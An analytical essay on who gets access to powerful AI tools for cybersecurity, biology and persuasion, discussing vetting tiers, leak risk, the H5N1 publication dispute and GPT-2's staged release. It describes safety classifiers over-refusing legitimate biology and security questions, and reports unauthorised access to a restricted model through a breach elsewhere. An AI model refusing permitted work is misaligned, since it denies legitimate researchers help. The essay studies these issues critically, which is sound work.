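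Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme had about 200 members at the time. But a large number of defenders doesn't by itself mean that each one needs the tool. If a thousand hospitals run the same patient-records system, its supplier can search it for flaws once and send them all the fix. The supplier can't, however, see how each hospital has set up its network, which old machines it has connected, or which passwords it never changed. Giving many defenders access is most useful for finding these local weaknesses, many of which can be found without a frontier model.

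The premise about shared weak points has the best evidence. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw, since patched by the maintainers, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* cites the XZ Utils case, a backdoor in an open-source project that could have given hackers control over millions of systems, and notes that unpaid workers often run such projects. A small team can therefore matter more to national security than a large company, which undermines any access rule based on an applicant's size or budget. But a small team may not have time to use another tool, and the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down evidently did not.

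#### Do more users mean more leaks?

The main objection to broad access is that each new user gives attackers another way in. Glasswing limited access to about fifty organisations, yet Bloomberg News reported that several unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly belonged to a private online chat group and used information from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

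Either side can cite the incident. It shows that leaks happen, but the reported cause was a breach elsewhere, so cutting the list in half might not have prevented it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of losing control of its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a given month is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A gatekeeper who wants to avoid any leaks has to keep the list very short. Serving thousands of defenders means assuming that someone unauthorised will get in, and preparing for it by limiting what each account can do, watching for unusual use and closing accounts quickly.

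That second approach seems reasonable for a hosted model but would be reckless for weights, which the developer can't recall. The objection is therefore strong against handing out weights or unlimited accounts, but much weaker against handing out thousands of accounts with narrow access.

### Matching the tool to the defender

*Differential access* means deliberately giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others. People who work on it distinguish three approaches, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous.

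- To *promote access* is to spread a capability widely and help defenders take it up, for instance with subsidies. It suits low-risk capabilities and those that public models already match.
- To *manage access* is to check users and give them different levels of access. It suits the middle range.
- To *deny by default* is to admit only a few defenders under close supervision. It is for the extreme case, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state.

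One way to judge the danger is a seven-level scale of skill from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from no cybersecurity skill at all to the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score in any area of cybersecurity then decides the approach. The gatekeeper also looks at each defender's *maturity*, meaning how well and how securely it can use the tool, and its *criticality*, meaning how much harm to others would follow from an attack on it. For a rural hospital, a large bank and a researcher who works alone, the approaches might come out like this:

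| Approach | Rural hospital | Large bank | Lone researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote | Subsidised tools, with outside help to run them | Ordinary purchase | Ordinary or early access |
| Manage | Normal safeguards, plus a security supplier with fuller access | Fewer safeguards after checks | Fewer safeguards for specific tasks, with monitoring |
| Deny by default | No direct access, but a trusted operator could test its network | Possibly supervised access | Very unlikely to get in |

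The bank does well in every row, though it probably needs the least help. It has a security team, can protect its accounts and would cause wide damage if it failed. The hospital is critical, but its security is not mature. A rule that requires more mature security as models become more capable will shut the hospital out just when its attackers improve, and could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

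Managed access can still help the hospital if the gatekeeper admits the companies that protect it, such as its software suppliers and the contractor that monitors its network. This works only if those companies exist and will serve a small customer at a price it can pay. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to promote access for organisations in a similar position. OpenAI subsidises access to its models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, which have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their security. The subsidy addresses the lack of budget, but these organisations still need people with time to do the work.

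Judging an independent researcher by how critical their own systems are misses most of their value. An attack on their laptop would harm almost nobody, but finding a flaw in a common library could protect millions of people. Independent researchers are also hard to vet because there is no company to check.

Under Anthropic's present rules, individual researchers can apply for Defense Access but not for the tier that allows exploit development. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a working exploit attached is "basically job done" for an engineer, who can verify it right away. Independent researchers may therefore be unable to use the model for the work that would save maintainers the most time. The rule isn't foolish,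 because exploit development would also be the most useful capability for a criminal posing as a researcher. A better compromise might be to let independent researchers work through an established organisation that takes responsibility for them.

Using the highest score to set the approach also has the drawback of restricting tasks where the model scores lower. A model that is excellent at writing exploits but only good at reading network logs would fall under the strict rules for both, although the hospital may only want help with its logs. Developers can partly avoid this by lifting safeguards task by task, as Anthropic does, instead of deciding on access to the whole model.

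### When a model refuses a defender

For defenders outside the vetted tiers, access depends on how often the ordinary model refuses them. To measure this, a tester would need a set of requests known to come from honest defenders, and would count how many the model refuses, diverts or answers worse than it could. Anthropic's public numbers don't measure this. The roughly 60% fall in cyber blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is a relative figure, and it mixes honest users with everyone else. A 60% fall could mean going from 50 blocks per 100 requests to 20, which would still badly hamper a security team, or from 5 to 2, which would hardly affect it.

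Even a well-built classifier will refuse many honest people if their requests look the same as attackers' requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for an exploit in the same words and 980 of them are defenders. A classifier that blocks 90% of these requests stops 18 attackers and 882 defenders. If the developer loosens it so that it blocks 60% fewer requests, about 529 more defenders and 11 more attackers get an answer.

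Whether that trade is worth making depends on what each of the 11 could do. If Anthropic is right that its looser safeguards are as robust as the old ones, the blocks it removed must have mostly affected recognisably harmless requests, such as general questions about security. That is an improvement, but eventually the only blocked requests left will be ones that attackers and defenders make in identical terms, and the developer will have to check who is asking.

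Anthropic aims to verify defenders within two days, but a defender in the middle of an attack may not have that long. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter warning about the growing threat. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories asked frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. A hospital would benefit only if someone had checked it beforehand, because a developer can't carefully vet strangers during an emergency, and an attacker could pretend to be a victim. Checking critical organisations in advance and activating their access when needed would solve most of the problem at little risk.

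### Results without the tool

Since August, Anthropic has widened access to Claude Mythos 5 partly by sharing what the model produces instead of the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can prompt the model freely and steer it towards harm, and much lower when the user receives only a specific product, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, and began working with security companies to run the model inside tools that hospitals and utilities already have. It also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) linked to the patching backlog.

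Anthropic went further in October with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. It periodically scans a project with the company's strongest models and sends the reports to the maintainers without human review. Maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and what kind of patch they'd find useful. In an early trial, professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Unreviewed reports don't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication, so volunteers don't have to rush to deal with a mistaken report.

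The scanner removes outside review as a bottleneck and moves the work to the maintainers. Anthropic says it is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. These are the teams that need the least help. Anthropic also accepts only established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security, and assesses each application individually. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports 116 applications by the time of the announcement.

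A maintainer with little time may well be better off with a good report than with the tool, because someone else has set up the scan and the report explains the flaw, how to reproduce it and sometimes how to fix it. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, received Mythos scans of two of its projects from outsiders. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* calls them specific and detailed enough to be valuable, though a donation from Anthropic paid for the foundation's own scanning work. Some other AI-generated reports have been much worse, and Arapov called those from about 18 months earlier "appalling".

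Reports are a poorer substitute for direct access to the model when defenders need to ask questions. A bank investigating a break-in wants to follow one clue to the next, and a periodic scan of its code won't help with that. A researcher developing a new way to find flaws needs to experiment with the model. The rural hospital has a more basic problem because Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, and most of the software a hospital runs belongs to its suppliers. The hospital would benefit more from a monitoring product that uses Mythos, if someone is there to respond to the alerts.

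A report isn't always safer than the tool, either. A patch is fairly harmless, but a description of an unfixed flaw with steps to reproduce it is close to what an attacker wants. The developer reduces this risk by controlling who receives the report and which software it covers, and so also decides which projects to scan and how often. Maintainers can opt out at any time, but they can't rerun the scanner if something in the code worries them the night before a release.

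## Biology: safety limits and access to science

Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching software. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it, and people stay exposed until a vaccine has been developed, tested, manufactured and delivered. Covid-19 vaccines came faster than any before them, yet British and American regulators authorised their first ones about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Attackers can therefore keep an advantage over defenders for much longer in biology than in software, and for longest in poor countries.

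Biological attackers also need hands-on laboratory skill, called *tacit knowledge*, which people usually learn by practising beside someone who already has it. A software exploit runs on any suitable computer, but written instructions for producing a virus don't help someone who can't keep a dish of cells alive. Much of the dispute over AI and biology is about whether a model can replace that in-person teaching. Biological attacks are too rare for their history to settle the question, so the evidence comes from experiments and AI companies' own tests.

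### Can a model teach laboratory skills?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly gave 77 people the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received no training beyond laboratory safety and no instructions on which materials to choose.

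The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect, which makes its result only weak evidence that the models added nothing. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

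The other measures slightly favor the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, the best reading seems to be that AI helped modestly.

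The participants' difficulties help explain why the effect wasn't larger. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, and a novice may not be able to recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Newer models may have fixed part of this. OpenAI says its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, improved most on a test of designing the DNA and enzymes for this kind of assembly. But the mid-2025 models also beat experts on biology benchmarks, and that didn't carry over to novices working in the lab. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so it's unclear how much the result has changed.

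The trial also differs from a real attack, which could be harder in some ways and easier in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would not have this help, but could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at questioning a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

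Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it.

Anthropic has reworded the second threshold. The earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without replacing the best specialists.

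Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In the June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it judged that the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treats the less capable Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and, according to its *Transparency Hub*, does the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

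Treating a model as having a capability is a precaution and doesn't prove that a novice with Opus 5 could build a weapon. The trial is much more direct evidence about novices, but it tested older models. It also provides almost no evidence about CB-2, since an expert can spot the wrong DNA sequence that a novice would order. Readers have to rely mainly on the company that sells current models to learn how much those models help skilled attackers.

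MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* is an outside check of the public evidence for Anthropic's September finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. It found that the evidence depends heavily on evaluations run by people, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Studies with human experts probably measure real danger better, but they are slow and expensive for outsiders to repeat.

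The evidence supports some caution about advanced biological assistance, but not treating every question about viruses as part of a weapons project, as the early safeguards nearly did.

### Classifiers and blocked research

Anthropic says that the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 catch a large fraction of the biology requests it considers dual-use, including virology. Opus 5 answers those requests instead. Since Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, the classifiers mainly restrict access to the additional skill of the Fable models. Honest scientists also lose access to that skill, a loss that may be small for a literature summary and large for designing a molecule.

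The best-documented blocks are those reported by people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company. The model also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, where science questions were flagged as biology or cybersecurity and a weaker model took over partway through. These results suggest that the first classifier reacted more to a question's subject than to its danger. They predate Anthropic's August update, which removed most of the biology diversions, and Fable 5.2, which reduced them further.

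Benchmark questions differ from research projects, though, and it is hard to find documented cases of a laboratory dropping or delaying a project because a model refused to help. This is weak evidence that no such cases exist, because a scientist who receives the weaker model's answer can't compare it with what the stronger model would have given, and has little reason to publish a complaint.

Anthropic says it accepted the tradeoff because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It has a separate verification programme for life scientists, but IntuitionLabs describes it as invite-only, so a laboratory that Anthropic hasn't invited can't apply for an exemption from the classifier.

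### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI chose to check users instead. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for companies and institutions in the United States, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The first named customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. OpenAI later opened applications worldwide, and its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* names another user, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

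Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. In its *Request access* form for the preview, OpenAI also asked for a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person accountable for safety, and tightly managed accounts. OpenAI now grants approval in two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited number of organisations.

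The present rules, in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, treat applicants differently by country and by type of institution:

| Applicant | In the United States | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Can apply for either tier | Can apply for either tier |
| University with an Enterprise agreement | Applies through that agreement | Applies through that agreement |
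| University laboratory without one | Can apply to the Rosalind Academic Plan, which has complimentary seats | Not eligible for the Academic Plan |
| Nonprofit, public-health or small company team with a defensive project | Can apply for free use | Can apply for free use (the criteria name no country) |
| Scientist with no institution | No route | No route |

Suppose two university laboratories, one in Nigeria and one in Ohio, study Lassa fever, a viral disease that kills people in West Africa every year. The Ohio laboratory can apply to the Academic Plan through its lead scientist. The Nigerian laboratory needs its university to sign a commercial agreement, or it has to present a defensive project to the biodefence programme, which does not give unsuccessful applicants detailed feedback. The Nigerian laboratory's research may be just as safe, and the published criteria give no reason why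 a small laboratory should be less dangerous at an American university. OpenAI may simply find American universities easier to verify.

OpenAI says that one approval doesn't extend to every department at a university just because people there have a university email address. The computing service at Washington University in St. Louis announced access for the university's researchers through a dedicated workspace. A well-staffed university can organise this more easily than a poor one.

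OpenAI has not announced how many institutions it has approved in each country, so outsiders cannot tell how uneven access has become. Most of the users it has named are large and American. They may be unrepresentative, since companies like to advertise famous customers, but the security requirements favour the same kind of institution.

OpenAI offers an easier route to its ordinary models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers clinical work, vaccine development and supervised teaching, among other uses. The Nigerian laboratory could plausibly qualify, but it would get a general model and not the specialised one.

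### Missing data and managed tools

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and propose new sequences. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters suit these tools badly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do and a novel threat won't match any list of known ones. They propose three tiers of checks on the user, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. The argument is persuasive for these tools but less so for chatbots, where the wording of a request often reveals something about its purpose.

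The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners trained Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA released in 2025, without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. The exclusion therefore probably stops users who lack the skill or computing power to retrain a model, who could include the Lassa laboratory as easily as an amateur attacker.

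More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling the tools instead, with stricter access for riskier ones. Carter and Butchello wrote the paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on biological and nuclear risks. NTI wants access arrangements that make security features hard to remove, which is difficult once users have a model's weights.

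Such a scheme would be fairer than blocking a whole subject, because low-risk tools could stay open to everyone. But its fairness depends on details that don't exist yet. After publishing the framework, NTI still had to define the risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the idea. An earlier NTI presentation, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, described balancing biosecurity with equitable access as feasible but laborious.

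CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform's intended users include public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. An organization that aims to serve those users has more reason to help an unfamiliar laboratory qualify for access than a company looking for large customers does.

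### How far the right to science reaches

The Lassa laboratory could also appeal to human rights law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the most detailed official interpretation. It describes a right to take part in science as well as to benefit from it, and rejects a division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that only receives the benefits. The committee adds that telling poor states to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power.

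Supporters of broad access can also argue that vetting may exclude researchers who would work on neglected diseases. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes about 95% of malaria deaths to its African region, which has relatively few of the large, well-funded institutions that vetting schemes favour. African patients will sometimes benefit when an approved company in Boston discovers a drug, but the company chooses which diseases to study, and the committee notes that private funders have neglected diseases that don't promise a profit. Local researchers are more likely to work on Lassa fever because their own hospitals treat it.

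A state may restrict the right only if the restriction is set by law, promotes the general welfare and is compatible with the nature of the right. The committee takes this to mean that a state should choose the least restrictive measure that would reasonably achieve its aim, and that the measure's burden shouldn't outweigh its benefit. Limits on the content of research need an especially strict justification. The committee allows more room for precaution when people apply a finding than when they investigate it.

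Under this standard, whether a refusal is justified depends on what the laboratory asks for. Refusing to help the scientists interpret a patient's test results protects almost nobody. A blanket refusal to help them grow the virus in a secure laboratory to test a vaccine doesn't meet the standard, because checking who they are is less restrictive and would probably work. If they ask which changes would make the virus spread through the air, the gatekeeper could reasonably refuse even an approved laboratory, since a single leak could do irreversible harm. It should still have to explain why supervised access wouldn't be enough.

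Investigating and applying are harder to separate in biology than the committee's wording suggests, because a method for making a pathogen more contagious is both a research finding and most of what someone needs to make a weapon. The right therefore gives people a strong claim to a fair chance of approval, but only a weak claim to any particular dangerous answer.

The committee also notes that international drug treaties class some substances as harmful and medically worthless, in some cases on thin scientific evidence, and that this has impaired research. Cannabis, for example, turned out to help with certain epilepsies. The committee wants states to revise such classifications regularly. It would be just as sensible to do the same with a list of forbidden biology topics.

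The right offers the Nigerian laboratory very little legal remedy, though. The Covenant binds states, and the general comments that interpret it aren't binding in themselves. The committee says that states should make technology companies respect human rights, including abroad. The United States is best placed to do this with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it signed the Covenant in 1977 and never ratified it, so it hasn't accepted the obligation.

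### The H5N1 papers

The idea of vetting access to dangerous biology is older than AI, and a well-known attempt at it failed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

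In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board wanted the government to create a way to share those details with people who had a legitimate need for them. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers paused this kind of work while the debate continued.

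No one found a workable way to share the details selectively, which would have meant deciding which scientists in which countries needed them and then stopping all of those scientists from passing them on. In February, experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva concluded that redaction wasn't practical and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Countries where the virus circulated could use the findings to watch for dangerous mutations.

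In March the board reconsidered after seeing revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012.

Selective access to AI could still work, even though it failed in this case. Anyone who received the missing pages could have copied them, whereas a company that hosts a model can cut off a user it has already approved. That removes much of the technical difficulty, although a user can still pass on an answer. The other difficulty is agreeing on who has a legitimate need. OpenAI and Anthropic now decide that themselves, and they have a working scheme partly because they don't need anyone else to agree.

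### Indonesia's virus samples

Fouchier's team had started from a virus isolated in Indonesia, which had already been in a separate dispute over H5N1. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to a WHO network for free, and manufacturers made vaccines from the viruses the network selected. Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. It expected that its people would be unable to afford such vaccines or would be among the last to get them.

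Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed national sovereignty over the viruses. Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because the network needed the samples to detect a pandemic early and prepare vaccines against it. The criticism had merit, but so did Indonesia's complaint. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and donations reached poor countries late.

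After four years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine manufacturer that receives them signs a contract and picks at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine doses to the WHO as it makes them, reserve 10% at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network that shares these samples also pay about half of its running costs each year.

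The framework linked sharing to benefits in advance, whereas the old arrangement had left the benefits to goodwill. But it covers only influenza with pandemic potential, so it did nothing for poor countries waiting for Covid-19 vaccines, and no influenza pandemic has yet tested the manufacturers' promises. Donated vaccine satisfies only part of the right to science as the UN committee understands it. The licences satisfy more of it, because they let a country make the vaccine itself.

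A similar contract for biological AI could give countries that supply pathogen data access to the models trained on it, subject to the same security checks as other users. But Indonesia succeeded because it held samples that the manufacturers needed and couldn't get elsewhere. Public databases already contain many pathogen sequences, and a developer can train on those without asking the country that collected them. The Lassa laboratory can bargain only with what it hasn't yet shared, and withholding that would slow research on the disease it is trying to cure.

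## Disinformation: limits on persuasion and synthetic media

Disinformation, unlike a virus, does its harm by changing what people believe. A gatekeeper that restricts an AI system to prevent disinformation is therefore restricting speech, and has to decide which speech is false or dishonest.

*Disinformation* is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. A voter who passes on the wrong polling date by mistake is spreading what researchers usually call *misinformation*. A comedian who invents absurd quotes for a minister expects the audience to know they are false, so there is no intent to deceive. A claim that a tax plan will ruin farmers may turn out to be wrong, but it is a contested opinion because nobody can check it yet.

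An AI system often can't tell disinformation from fiction or jokes. If a user asks for a recording in which the president admits to taking bribes, the user could be making a film, playing a joke or forging evidence. The gatekeeper has to guess the user's intent or judge whether a claim is true, and it can get the truth wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove posts claiming that the Covid-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when the US government was openly investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

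Disinformation is also the safety reason most open to abuse, because a government gains directly from classifying criticism of itself as disinformation. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about their army. Even an honest gatekeeper faces the problem that the capabilities in question have many harmless uses. Persuasion can rely on true claims, and most *synthetic media* (images, audio or video made or altered with AI) deceive nobody.

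### How well AI persuades

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

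| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. Most returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by about 4 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

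The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. These correlations don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but they suggest that someone using a chatbot to deceive people would not be much less persuasive than someone using it to tell the truth.

It's hard to see how a developer could withhold this capability. The models used for persuasion were ordinary commercial ones instructed to persuade by giving information, which is also how a model explains a disease or a tax form. Making every answer short and slow would probably work, but it would make the product worse for everyone.

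Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that restriction gives the developer power. A company that decides which positions its models will argue for could tilt a political contest even if both sides had the same access. Cheap persuasion, on the other hand, could help a small charity compete with a rich one. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence.

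### From persuasion to votes

None of these results measure votes. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

If a campaign got 5% of voters into one such conversation, the average attitude across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points out of 100 immediately afterwards, and less than 0.1 points of that shift would remain several months later. Changing votes is harder than changing attitudes, because people can agree with a policy and vote against the party that proposes it. Real campaigns would also struggle to hold a stranger's attention for 14 minutes without paying for it. Because the effect fades, there is some reason to worry more about the last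 days before a vote than about the rest of the year. The effects of repeated conversations might also add up, but nobody has tested this.

Studies of actual elections have mostly counted content. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.9% of election-related images on social media as *deepfakes*, meaning AI-made or AI-altered. Most were harmless or nonpolitical, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were rarer but attracted more engagement. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that deceptive use of AI in the many elections of 2024 fell short of researchers' expectations, with some exceptions.

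Brazil's 2026 campaign looks worse. El Mostrador's *Elecciones en Brasil* (2026) reports that the fact-checkers Aos Fatos found 50 TikTok posts, with 7.4 million views in total, in which AI-generated "voters" announced whom they supported. But view counts don't measure persuasion, and some viewers may have recognised the fakes.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and media than to change how people see a particular candidate. Once voters know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. Withholding a single company's model would do little to prevent this.

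The evidence supports concern about persuasion at scale and well-timed forgeries, but it doesn't show that AI content has decided an election. A government that cites disinformation to justify a broad restriction is relying on a danger that researchers have measured mainly in experiments.

### GPT-2: withheld in February, released in November

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on about eight million web pages that could continue any text a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

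Many researchers objected that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims without the full model, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and released GPT-2 in stages: a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Between stages, it watched for misuse and gave the larger versions to outside research groups.

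OpenAI reported what it had learned when it released the full model:

- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The 774-million version scored 6.72, so the last stage of withholding had protected people from very little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their ideologies.
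- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low for a detector to be used alone.

In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI's restriction had become largely ineffective within six months.

The lack of misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented some, or propagandists may have had no use for a model that became incoherent after a page. Human writers were already cheap, so the model probably added little risk. Staged release still had advantages over refusing to release the model, because each stage produced evidence for the next decision and everyone could see that the restriction was ending. But it depended on the danger growing gradually with the model's size, which wouldn't hold if one version suddenly acquired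 a dangerous skill.

### Voice cloning: still restricted

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model, in late 2022. The model can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). In 2023 the company used it for preset voices made with professional actors. BGR reported that OpenAI then planned to let up to 100 developers clone voices in March 2024, under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI postponed the launch and announced a small preview instead.

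OpenAI's stated reason was the risk that people would imitate others' voices, especially in an election year. This had already happened that January, when thousands of voters received calls in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice just before New Hampshire's presidential primary. But Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some to the public. By holding back, OpenAI could keep its own product out of a scandal without making cloned voices much harder to get. American regulators could also punish misuse, and they fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

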